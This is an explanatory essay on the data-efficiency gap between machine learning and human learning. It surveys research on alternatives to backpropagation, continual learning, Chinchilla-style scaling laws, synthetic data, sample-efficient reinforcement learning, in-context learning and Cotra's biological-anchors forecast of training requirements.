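The brain probably doesn't use backpropagation, at least in the form computers use. Backpropagation sends errors backwards through the same connection strengths that carried the signal forwards. Synapses work in one direction, and nobody knows how a separate return path could keep an accurate copy of their strengths. The algorithm also finishes its forward calculation before starting the backward one and coordinates changes across every layer, and neither step has an obvious counterpart in the brain.

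Even if the brain doesn't use backpropagation, its learning rule may not need less data. Predictive coding is a well-developed alternative. Each layer of a predictive-coding network predicts the activity of its neighbour. The units adjust their activity until the mismatches are as small as possible, and then each connection changes using only information available at its two ends. It is much easier to imagine a brain doing this than backpropagation. But Whittington and Bogacz showed in 2017 that such a network can make nearly the same weight changes as backpropagation. To the extent that it does, it should need about the same amount of data.

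*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song et al., 2024) argues that the differences can be useful. In backpropagation, the weights change first and the network's activity changes as a result. In prospective configuration, the principle the paper proposes, the network first settles into the activity it should have after learning, and then the weights change to make that activity easier to produce.

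In one example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear has a damaged ear and hears nothing. Backpropagation corrects the mistaken expectation of sound partly by weakening the connections from the sight of the river, which the expectation of salmon also uses. The bear then expects salmon less, although it can still smell them. In prospective configuration, the units settle before the connections change, so the network can strengthen the route to the smell while it weakens the route to the sound, and the bear still expects salmon.

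In simulations, Song and colleagues found that this approach learned better than backpropagation when there were few examples, when examples arrived one at a time, and when the task kept changing. People seem to have an advantage over machines in these conditions. But the networks were small, and the tasks were simple compared with learning a language.

Few people have tested rules of this kind at scale for saving data, so we don't know whether they could narrow the gap. The usual objection is that they have not matched backpropagation with Adam on large models. They were a response to limits of biology that computer chips don't have, such as noisy signals and little long-distance communication. Many of them also need repeated rounds of settling for every example, which takes a lot of computation. The objection is fair, but it mixes up data efficiency with compute efficiency. A rule that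 needed a tenth of the data and a hundred times the computation would look like a failure to a company with plenty of text, even though it used data more efficiently.

### Learning one thing after another

People can learn French without forgetting how to cook, but a network trained by gradient descent on one task and then another often loses the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught a network to add one to single-digit numbers and then to add two, and it quickly lost the ability to add one. Because the tasks share weights, training on the second overwrites what the network learned from the first.

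Developers avoid forgetting mainly by mixing old and new examples together, so that every subject keeps influencing the weights. This works well in pre-training, where all the data is available at the start. It takes a lot of computation afterwards, because teaching the model something new may mean showing it a great deal of old material again. Forgetting therefore does more to explain why a model usually stops learning after release than why it was trained on trillions of tokens.

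Networks can also lose the ability to learn new things. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) gave networks a long series of tasks, each to tell two kinds of picture apart. A network scored 89% on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a simple linear model. It no longer had to remember the earlier tasks, so it had not run out of room. Many of its units had stopped responding or become copies of one another, so gradient descent's small steps could no longer change them in useful ways.

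Dohare and colleagues restored the ability by regularly resetting a few of the least useful units to random values. They conclude that continual learning needs a source of random variation as well as gradient descent. This is some of the most direct published evidence against gradient descent, but it supports a fairly mild version of the complaint, because the repair keeps gradient descent and adds a small step. The finding also concerns networks that learn for a very long time, so it doesn't explain why a new network needs so much data.

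Shuffling the data can reduce the hazards of learning in sequence, but LeDoux (2026) argues in *The Order Is The Message* that it also throws away useful information. A child hears a sentence about a dog, sees the dog and then hears another sentence about it, while a network trained on shuffled data may encounter those three things millions of examples apart.

LeDoux tested how the order of training examples affects learning in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, here with 9,973 hours. The networks trained on 0.3% of the possible problems, or about 300,000 of them. After 5,000 passes, a network that saw the examples in a new random order on every pass solved 0.30% of unseen problems. Two networks that saw the same examples in a fixed order on every pass reached 99.5%, one after 487 passes and the other after 659. One of those two fixed orders was chosen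 at random. A third fixed order, which LeDoux designed to be harmful, prevented learning.

The proposed mechanism is that each update moves the weights slightly and so changes the gradient that the next example produces. These side effects mostly cancel out if the order of the examples keeps changing, but if the order stays the same they may add up to something useful.

The difference is very large, given that the update rule and the examples stayed the same. But the result comes from a preprint by a single independent researcher, and the task has a neat mathematical structure that language doesn't have. People also don't learn to talk by hearing the same sentences in the same order 487 times. In earlier work, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran thousands of experiments on the order of training data and found that arranging it from easy to hard helped only marginally when the data was clean and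 training ran to the end. Entrants to BabyLM who tried similar arrangements also gained little. LeDoux replies that Wu and colleagues still shuffled the examples within each stage, so their experiments did not test a fixed order.

### One missing method or several familiar ones

Byrnes thinks the main thing missing is a kind of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has discovered yet. A model-based learner builds a world model, which is a learned simulator of its surroundings, and uses it to try out actions before taking them. The reinforcement learning that companies apply to language models mostly lacks this step.

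Byrnes's evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* he describes it as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. It starts out random and learns vision, language and engineering. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of how it works. Byrnes argues that if one of them were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a program that did all those things, and nobody has. He argues that such a valuable method could still be undiscovered because simple ideas sometimes take a surprisingly long time to find, and gives wheels on suitcases as an example.

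The cortex is better evidence that an efficient method exists than that the method is simple, because even a small genome has room for many separate tricks.

The rival explanation is that several familiar factors together produce the gap. On this view, people start with better priors and useful innate rewards, they learn with a world model, and their brains are much larger than today's networks. Companies have also had little reason to economise on data while text was cheap. This is plausible, and there is some evidence for each factor, but nobody has shown that their combined effect matches the size of the gap. The factors overlap, since a good world model is also a good prior, so we can't just multiply their separate effects.

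The two sides disagree about whether imagined practice should count as data. Model-based programs can learn from few real experiences because they practise heavily inside their own simulators. Byrnes uses the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing about 40 million games against itself. Suppose a later version needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and played the other 39,999,900 in simulation. Byrnes says he would still care about the 40 million, because a person can't come close to that much mental practice, and someone imagining a game isn't paying much attention to anything else. His objection is strong if we want to explain how people learn, but it matters less to a company that is short of data and has spare computers.

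Small gradient steps are not themselves the cause of the gap under either diagnosis. Existing model-based programs learn their world models by gradient descent, and most of the familiar factors concern the prior, the objective or the architecture. The larger disagreement is about computation. Byrnes expects the missing method to need far less data and far less computation, while supporters of the rival view expect most further savings in data to require more computation. One of them gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing model-based program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The enlarged program would need over a thousand times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla.

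The light bulb problem provides an example for each side. If the bulb is perfectly reliable, Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, can find the right switches from a little over 50 examples with very little calculation. It needs less data and less computation than single-pass gradient descent. But Gaussian elimination fails if the bulb occasionally gives the wrong answer. Barak and colleagues report that researchers believe every method in this case needs an amount of calculation that grows steeply with the number of relevant switches, even when a few dozen examples are enough to determine the answer.

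## Can larger models or better training close the gap?

A larger network usually learns more from the same text than a smaller one, so one proposal for closing the gap is to build bigger networks. The human brain has roughly 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. That is 15 to 20 times the number of parameters in the largest current models, according to estimates by Patel and in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. If a synapse plays about the same role as a parameter, which is only a guess, people may need less data partly because their networks are so big.

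### What size alone can do

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. From the results they fitted what people now call the Chinchilla scaling law. It predicts a model's loss, L, from its number of parameters, N, and its number of training tokens, D:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

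Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited network size and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^a is the loss added by limited network size, N, and B/D^b is the loss added by limited data, D.

Training takes an amount of calculation roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against data. Making N 1% larger cuts the size penalty by about a%, and making D 1% smaller raises the data penalty by about b%. At the best balance these two effects cancel:

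a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size penalty is then b/a times the data penalty, and the two together come to (1 + b/a) times the data penalty. In an infinitely large network the size penalty disappears. The data penalty could then grow by a factor of (1 + b/a) before the loss returned to its old level. Since the data penalty depends on D^b, the infinite network needs less data by a factor of:

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

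With the 2022 exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the saving is a factor of about 8.5. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original results from a published graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, give a factor of about 7.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, 14,000 times the 100 million words that BabyLM assumes for a 13-year-old. By the corrected formula, a network 15 times as large would reach the same loss with about a quarter of the data. An infinitely large network would still need about 190 billion tokens, 1,900 times the 13-year-old's total.

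Patel makes the same calculation, rounds the answer to ten, and concludes from it that people are on a different scaling curve. He adds that other constants would lead to the same conclusion, which is consistent with the algebra. Whatever the value of b, the saving stays below e^(1/a), which is about 19 when a is 0.34. A thousandfold saving would require a to be below 0.145.

The form of the law could also be wrong. Adding the two penalties together assumes that extra parameters help by the same amount however much data there is. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, show that this assumption fails when a network is very large or very small for its data, and an infinite network is the most extreme case there is. Their version raises the sum of the penalties to a power, k:

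L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

The best balance still satisfies the same condition, so the formula for the saving carries over with newly fitted exponents. Videau and colleagues fitted both laws to an existing collection of training runs called Farseer and to a collection of their own. Their exponents give these savings:

| Law and data | a | b | Saving from infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla law, 2022 constants | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 |
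| Chinchilla law, corrected constants | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 |
| Chinchilla law, Farseer runs | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Chinchilla law, Meta's own runs | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 |
| Coupled law, Farseer runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 |
| Coupled law, Meta's own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 |

The saving varies a good deal, but none of these values comes near the thousands that the gap would require.

All of them assume a starting model with the best balance of size and data, and many released models don't have it. A company that expects to run a model billions of times prefers a small one because it is cheaper to run, and makes up for its size by training it on more text. The smallest Llama 3.1 has 8 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the corrected formula, a balanced model with about 34 billion parameters would reach the same loss on 640 billion tokens, or 23 times fewer, though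 this estimate is rough because Llama's training text was different. Some of the enormous ratios between the amounts of data that machines and people need therefore come from companies saving on running costs. Cars may also need extra data because their models are small. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the computer in a current Tesla has room for about 32 billion parameters at most, so the network that steers the car may need far more miles than a larger one would.

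Loss is also an odd basis for comparing models with people, because people are worse than even the language models of 2022 at guessing the next token. Taken literally, the corrected law predicts that a network with 150 trillion parameters, after reading an adult's 200 million words once, would do no better than a balanced network with 70 million parameters and 1.9 billion tokens, which is very small by today's standards. Either people learn in a way the law doesn't describe, or next-token loss is a poor measure of what they have learned, and probably both are true. Byrnes accepts that the story of the brain as a gigantic language model is coherent, but he rejects it, partly because brains keep learning and partly because the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

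### Reusing the same text

The Chinchilla law describes networks trained on each piece of text once, but developers can reuse text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues as finding that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as the same amount of new text. After that, the benefit of each further pass falls quickly. Repetition can therefore cut the amount of text needed by a little under a factor of four without changing the training method.

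In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how much further a developer could go with a fixed supply of text and unlimited computation. They used 200 million tokens of web text, roughly as much as a child encounters, and first tried making more passes over the text and using larger networks. Both eventually made the results worse. The networks overfitted, which means they memorised their training text at the expense of predicting new text, and a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With ordinary training settings, an infinitely large network would therefore not achieve the data saving that the Chinchilla calculation predicts.

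One remedy was much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, which discourages memorising. The best setting was up to 30 times the usual one, and with it larger networks were reliably better. The other was to train several networks separately, each from a different random start, and average their predictions. Kim and colleagues suggest this works because each network picks up different features of the text. Averaging three networks of 300 million parameters each beat the best result the researchers predicted for a single network of any size.

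The researchers measured the saving by how much text the standard approach would need to reach the same loss. It would need 2.29 times as much to match stronger weight decay, and 5.17 times as much to match both remedies together. These figures are extrapolations to infinitely many parameters and, for the second, infinitely many networks. The best combination they actually trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters, matched the standard approach with 3.75 times as much text. They repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar savings, but nobody has tried it on trillions.

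The same paper reports a much larger data saving in mathematics. Kim and colleagues further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter language model on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token mathematics collection. An average of eight such models scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a model trained on the whole collection scored 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit of their method, because the model trained on the whole collection used settings from earlier work. Reducing the batch size alone raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the same change might have improved the score with the whole collection too.

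Another way to get more from the same text is to change the training task. A diffusion language model learns to fill in words that have been hidden at random, instead of always predicting the next one. Each pass over a sentence hides different words, so repeated passes might stay useful for longer. Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) argue that diffusion beats ordinary next-token training when data is scarce. Fraij and Dauncey (2025), in *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency*, found the opposite on 302,000 tokens of Shakespeare. Their best next-token model needed 6.58 bits to encode each unseen token and their best diffusion model needed 7.08, where fewer is better. The diffusion model also needed a larger network and 31 passes over the data instead of 18, although its performance worsened less when training continued well past the best stopping point. The comparison slightly understates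 diffusion's performance, because its score is only an upper limit on the bits it needs, and the dataset is hundreds of times smaller than the number of words a child encounters. Diffusion may save data on larger collections, but this experiment gives no reason to expect a large saving.

### Making new training data

Developers can also use computation to generate more training text. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes one such method, *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), by Yang and colleagues. They search a collection of text for pairs of documents on related subjects, train a model to write one document of each pair from the other, and then run that model over the whole collection to produce new documents. Ordinary pre-training treats each document separately, so it makes no direct use of the fact that two documents may express the same idea in different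 ways.

Yang and colleagues trained models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens, including synthetic documents. They compared these with models that repeated the original text and with models that had 20 times as much real text. The synthetic documents improved question-answering by up to about 60% as much as the extra real text did. Because each additional document helps less than the last, matching 60% of the improvement takes less than 60% of the extra text. If scores rise by the same amount with every doubling of the data, 60% of the improvement from a 20-fold increase corresponds to about six times the original data.

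The synthetic data does not have to be language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on moving patterns in a 12-by-12 grid. Each cell holds one of ten values, and a fixed rule updates it based on the values around it. Every sequence uses a new, randomly chosen rule, so the model has to infer the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one. After 164 million tokens, they switched to ordinary text, mathematics or code.

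For models with 1.6 and 3 billion parameters, this lowered perplexity by 4% to 6%. (Perplexity is a version of loss, expressed as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among.) The models also needed 1.3 to 1.6 times less data to reach a given loss, counting the grid tokens. The patterns prepared the models better than 1.6 billion tokens of web text did. The effect on reasoning tests was smaller. With 32 attempts per problem, a model solved 37.9% of school mathematics problems at least once, up from 36.6%.

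Stern and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 and reached a much less favourable conclusion. With the original settings, grid training improved perplexity by 5.4%. When they narrowed the range of random starting values for the part of the network that represents tokens, models with and without grid training both improved, but those without it improved more, which closed the gap. In their experiments, using the same computation to train on real text instead always worked at least as well. Even with only 100 million tokens of real text, training on them repeatedly reduced loss more than any of the synthetic preparations did.

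Lee and colleagues' largest models are bigger than any that Stern and colleagues tested, so the original effect may survive at larger scale. But a gain that depends on the starting values is a weak reason to expect the gap to close. Stern and colleagues still found some advantage when they gave the synthetic stage more computation and allowed only 50 or 100 million tokens of real text, but it was gone by a billion tokens. A child hears about 50 to 100 million tokens, so this result is consistent with the view that a good prior matters most for a learner with little data.

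### Learning from fewer attempts

The largest savings in data come from reinforcement learning. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns Atari games from 400,000 frames each, or about two hours of play. It plans with a learned world model and revisits old experience to learn more from it as that model improves. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, its median score across 26 games is 1.29 and its mean is 2.43, where 1 is the human benchmark.

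The mean obscures how much the program's performance varies between games. The program beats the human score on 15 of the 26 games, often easily. It scored about 62,000 on Asterix, compared with 8,500 for the human benchmark. But it scored 100 on Private Eye, against a benchmark of about 70,000, and 2,000 on Seaquest, against 42,000. It tends to fail at games that require a long sequence of actions before any reward, or a systematic search of a large area. Earlier programs also struggled with these games until Agent57, which used curiosity rewards and 42 years of play.

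These results are good evidence against the general claim that gradient descent can't learn quickly. EfficientZero V2 starts from random weights, with no information about ladders or monsters, and after two hours of play it beats people at many games that depend on quick reactions. It does worst at games where a person's existing knowledge would suggest what to try.

Dreamer 4, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), applies the same general idea to Minecraft, a game in which finding a diamond takes thousands of decisions. Its predecessor, DreamerV3, had collected diamonds by playing the game itself. Dreamer 4 instead learns a simulator from 2,500 hours of recorded human play and practises entirely inside it, without interacting with the game during training. It was the first program to obtain diamonds this way. It outperformed earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data, though 2,500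 hours is still more than a year of full-time play. Only 100 of those hours needed records of the players' keyboard and mouse inputs, because the program could learn most of the game's behaviour from video alone.

Programs can also save data by choosing what to ask. Companies often adjust a language model's behaviour by having people choose the better of two answers, then training the model to produce answers that people are likely to prefer. Usually they collect all the choices before training. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, instead updated the model after every batch of 64 questions. They also estimated how uncertain their predictions of people's preferences were, and used this to choose which pairs of answers to ask about next. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their method trained a 9-billion-parameter model as well as the standard method did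 with 200,000.

This is much like flipping one switch at a time in the light-bulb puzzle instead of watching random settings. But the choices in the experiment were made by a larger Google model trained on real human preferences, and real people may be less consistent or harder to predict. Asghari and colleagues also expect the saving to reach a factor of 1,000 with a million choices, but this is an extrapolation, since their training set had only 200,000 questions. Even if they are right, the saving would apply to adjusting a model that had already learned from trillions of tokens.

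### Learning in context

All these experiments measure how efficiently a network learns by changing its weights. A trained language model can learn much faster in context, where the temporary activity in its layers changes to suit a new task as it processes the input. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a leading model will often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, use a programming tool correctly after reading its manual once, or follow the conventions of a company's code within a single session. The post also cites recent progress on ARC-AGI, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles.

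Since gradient descent produced this ability, a network may need trillions of tokens to acquire a good set of concepts and then only a few examples to apply them, as a child who already knows about animals needs to hear the word "zebra" only once or twice to learn it. The cellular automata experiment offers some support. Every grid sequence has a new rule, so the training mainly teaches a model to infer rules from context. Lee and colleagues found that most of what transferred to language was in the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that relate different positions in the input.

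Gradient descent can learn quickly if it starts from the right weights. Tandon and colleagues (2025) designed a form of pre-training that prepares a model to learn from its input by gradient descent while it is in use. Small changes to the weights then had an effect similar to in-context learning.

Models learning in context still seem to need more examples than people do in some cases. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared people with o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, on a guessing game. The player sees one to four numbers that share a property, then judges whether each number from 1 to 100 belongs with them. The experiment used 255 sets of examples and took the human answers from an earlier study.

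When people saw only the number 15, they thought nearby numbers and other multiples of 5 might also belong. The language model, o1-mini, mostly accepted only 15. Bazigaran and Sohn also compared both with a statistical model that weighs many possible rules. On a scale where 0 means identical answers, people were 0.36 away from the statistical model and o1-mini was 0.56 away. With four examples, o1-mini was about as close to it as people were. o1-mini's answers looked more like those of a player who picks the rule that fits the examples most tightly. With one example, that rule may cover hardly any other numbers.

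There is no correct answer after seeing only one number, however, and 15 alone is a defensible guess. The statistical model was also already known to describe human answers well, so that measure favored people. Bazigaran and Sohn tried three other models, all older than the current generation, which did worse than o1-mini. Newer models may do better. The study shows that people and one model guessed differently, but it is weak evidence about how much data either needs to learn a useful skill.

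A greater limitation of in-context learning is that the model loses what it learned when the session ends, unless someone saves it as notes or trains it into the weights. Companies also buy many worked examples from experts, which suggests that a few examples in the input aren't enough for every skill.

### Do the savings multiply?

An optimist could multiply the savings from the pre-training results. Infinite model size saves a factor of 7, repetition 4, weight decay and averaging 5, rewritten documents perhaps 6, and cellular automata 1.6. The product, about 1,300, would cut Chinchilla's ratio from 14,000 to about 10 and Qwen 3's from 180,000 to about 130.

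But the factors overlap. Kim and colleagues' standard baseline already repeats its text, and its best network was about 60 times as large as the Chinchilla rule recommends for 200 million tokens. Their 5.17-fold figure also assumes infinitely large networks, so multiplying it by the full saving from size counts some of that saving twice. Repeating text and rewriting documents both extract more from the same text, which contains limited information. The cellular automata gain may come entirely from the choice of starting values.

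The results also come from different conditions. One team trained on 200 million tokens and another on a trillion, and some measured loss while others measured test scores. If we count overlapping gains once, a combined saving of tens of times seems reasonable, though this is a judgement. Chinchilla would then still use at least a hundred times as much data as a child. The savings in Atari and in preference labels shouldn't be multiplied in, because they apply to other kinds of data.

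Patel doubts that training has become much more data-efficient in recent years and thinks most progress has come from more and better data. He points to a finding by Epoch, a research group, that openly released models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He argues that data must be driving progress, because rivals can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers but can't copy training tricks that way. The finding gives his view some support, but rivals can also learn training tricks by reading published research and hiring people who know them.

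Most methods that save data use more computation. Kim and colleagues achieved their 3.75-fold data saving with five networks, each about 140 times the recommended size and each trained for about 16 passes over the text. Training all five took about 11,000 times as much computation as a single pass by one network of the recommended size. The computation needed to run the trained system is easier to reduce. Kim and colleagues trained one small network partly on text generated by an average of eight networks. It kept 83% of the benefit of averaging and took an eighth of the computation to run.

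*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives cellular automata as an example of a method that saved both data and computation, but Stern and colleagues' results cast doubt on that example. None of this rules out the undiscovered method that Byrnes expects, though the known methods give little sign of it. Using more computation to reduce the need for data may still suit AI companies well. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used for pre-training grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%.

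## How much data would human-level AI need, and can it be supplied?

If better training cuts the need for data only by a factor of tens, developers will have to find the rest. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, made the first full estimate of how much data that might be. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

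Cotra agreed with much of the case against SGD. She thought that transformative AI would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, that SGD is far less efficient, and that researchers were unlikely to design a human-like learning procedure by hand. But she expected that SGD could find a network that learns more efficiently than SGD itself does, much as evolution produced the human brain. On this view, SGD can succeed if someone pays for a long enough search.

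### A brain-sized network

Cotra's formula for the calculation in a training run is:

calculation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs in a "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much information as a person does in one second. Cotra estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and sets F ten times higher, at about 10¹⁶, because engineers' designs are probably less efficient than evolution's.

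P is the number of parameters. Cotra assumes the model has about the same ratio of parameters to computing speed as the networks of 2020. This gives roughly 300 trillion parameters, not far from the number of synapses in the brain.

A network with P parameters needs K × P^α training samples. With her values of K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, doubling the number of parameters raises the number of samples by 74%. A network with 300 trillion parameters needs about 650 trillion samples.

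The effective horizon length, H, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. This may be a single word for a model that predicts the next word, but it could be years for one that runs a company. The median is 32 seconds per sample in Cotra's short-horizon case and about a year in her long-horizon case.

| | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
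| Experience per sample | 32 seconds | 1 year |
| Number of samples | 650 trillion | 650 trillion |
| Total experience | 660 million years | 650 trillion years |
| Operations | 2 × 10³² | 2 × 10³⁸ |

The longer horizon alone makes the second case about a million times as demanding as the first. (Cotra's own medians are about 10³¹ and 10³⁸, because she combines ranges of values rather than single values.) Even the short case requires 20 million times as much experience as a 32-year-old has had.

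### Seconds or years

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She argues for a long horizon because evolution probably selected animals for learning well, and it takes something like a generation to find out which of two animals learns better. SGD might therefore need months or years of experience per sample to select for the same ability.

Cotra also worked out a smaller case, a network of 3 billion parameters that could master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. With an hour of play per sample, the formula gives 65 billion samples, or about 7 million years of play. She put the cost at $200 million and was not surprised that nobody had spent that much on it.

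Developers have several ways to shorten the horizon. A human judge can reward a step likely to help later, as parents praise children for brushing their teeth. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some skills may also carry over from short tasks to long ones. OpenAI Five, a program that played the strategy game Dota, became very strong with a horizon of about 2 minutes, although a game lasts about 20 minutes.

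The average horizon depends heavily on how much training goes to long tasks. In one of Cotra's models, a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%, and nobody knows the right share.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a post by a researcher at Epoch, concludes that the hypothesis is too hard to measure to be much use in forecasting. It also suggests that a simple calculation usually overstates the requirement, since a developer can train mostly on short tasks and only a little on long ones. People learning to run a company also probably get much of their feedback in far less than a year.

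Language models have since provided some evidence for the short end of Cotra's range. Developers train them mostly to predict the next token, yet by early 2026 the models could complete some software tasks that take people hours. This suggests that much of what a model learns from short samples carries over to longer work. The evidence is indirect, because Cotra's horizon concerns the experience behind each training sample, not the length of the finished task.

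### What the forecast got wrong

Cotra combined the horizon cases with several other comparisons to biology. According to Epoch AI's summary, she gave 65% of the weight to brain-sized networks, split between short, medium and long horizons. She then used these weights and forecasts of spending and chip prices to reach a median date of about 2050.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) calls a date in the 2050s no longer plausible and traces the error mainly to one number. Cotra assumed that training methods would become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch later estimated 200%. Combined with the growth in chips and spending, this made effective computation grow 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold her assumptions implied. The model requires effective computation to grow by about twelve powers of ten, which takes 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the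 faster one.

Cotra relied mostly on one study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She guessed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. Later research found that methods improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, because researchers have not yet used up the simple improvements on the hard ones.

The correction concerns compute efficiency, though, and a method that needs a third of the compute may still need just as much data. Cotra calculates what it would cost to process 660 million years of experience, but she assumes that developers can obtain the data and training environments.

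### One lifetime of experience

Another of Cotra's comparisons, the lifetime anchor, starts from the amount of computation a human brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ operations, which would have cost around $10 million in 2019. Cotra multiplied the number of operations by about a thousand, partly because current networks need far more data than a person, and gave the result only 5% of the weight. She reasoned that if training were that cheap, some company would already have done it.

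Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, rejects both the multiplier and the low weight. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the brain's learning algorithm is quite different from those of today's networks and that someone eventually works it out. A program that learns as the brain does should need about as much data as the brain. Companies haven't built such a program because nobody knows how the brain's algorithm works, so its absence is weak evidence of how much it would take to train one.

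He even expects the program to need less calculation than the 10²⁴ estimated for simulating a brain. He compares this to a laptop, which can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Under these assumptions, he thinks a full training run could plausibly cost under $10 million.

Byrnes's estimate of the experience required differs from Cotra's short-horizon case by a factor of 20 million. If Byrnes is right, supply would hardly matter, because he expects videos, books and virtual environments to provide nearly all of that experience. But he is estimating how much experience the algorithm would need if it exists, which is not evidence that it does or that anyone is close to developing it.

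### The stock of text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projects that, if trends continue, language models will be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) cites an estimate of 2028, or possibly 2026 if companies train models on more text than the best balance of model size and data requires.

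The published training sets fit this forecast fairly well. Chinchilla and Qwen 3 came out about three years apart, and if training sets kept growing at the rate they did between the two, one would reach 300 trillion tokens about two years after Qwen 3, in 2027. A stock of 1,000 trillion tokens would last only about a year longer, so uncertainty about the size of the stock makes little difference to the date.

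Repetition doesn't extend the stock much further, because Villalobos and colleagues already allowed for multiple passes when they arrived at 300 trillion.

Whether the stock of 300 trillion tokens is enough depends on the model. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, it would support a model with 15 trillion parameters. Patel estimates that the current leading models have 5 trillion, which would require 100 trillion tokens. Cotra's network of 300 trillion parameters would need 20 times the stock. Her own formula gives 650 trillion samples, which is only about twice the stock if each token counts as a sample. If a sample instead lasts 32 seconds, at about 3 tokens a second, the requirement is about 200 times the stock.

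There therefore seems to be enough text to train models somewhat larger than today's, but clearly not enough to train a brain-sized one in the same way. This limits one way of reaching human-level AI, since nobody has shown that a brain-sized network is necessary.

Images and video contain a lot of information that nobody has written down. Bouchard objects that AI can't learn from video in anything like the way language models learn from text, and considers this an unsolved research problem that more data won't fix. Dreamer 4 is a partial counterexample, since it learned most of how Minecraft behaves from video alone. But Minecraft is much simpler than a kitchen, and a video of someone cooking doesn't record how hard they press on the knife.

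That difference can be large in robotics. According to Patel, a person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, but companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations and still haven't produced robots that can do complex, open-ended work.

### Making data by trial and error

Developers can also use computation to generate training data. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a kind of synthetic data generation, because the model's own successful attempts become its training data. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result, so nobody has to write out the solutions.

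But each attempt may teach the model very little. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, draws largely on the philosopher Toby Ord to argue that a single score after hundreds of pages of reasoning doesn't show which page contained the mistake.

A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is:

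−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

This comes to one bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds one time in ten, and 0.011 bits when it succeeds one time in a thousand. If an attempt runs to 200 pages, or about 130,000 tokens, pre-training on the same amount of human writing would supply about 520,000 bits, at the 4 bits per token used earlier. The score therefore supplies at most about 1/500,000 as much information. According to Wiblin, Ord estimates that this kind of training may be only a millionth as compute-efficient as pre-training.

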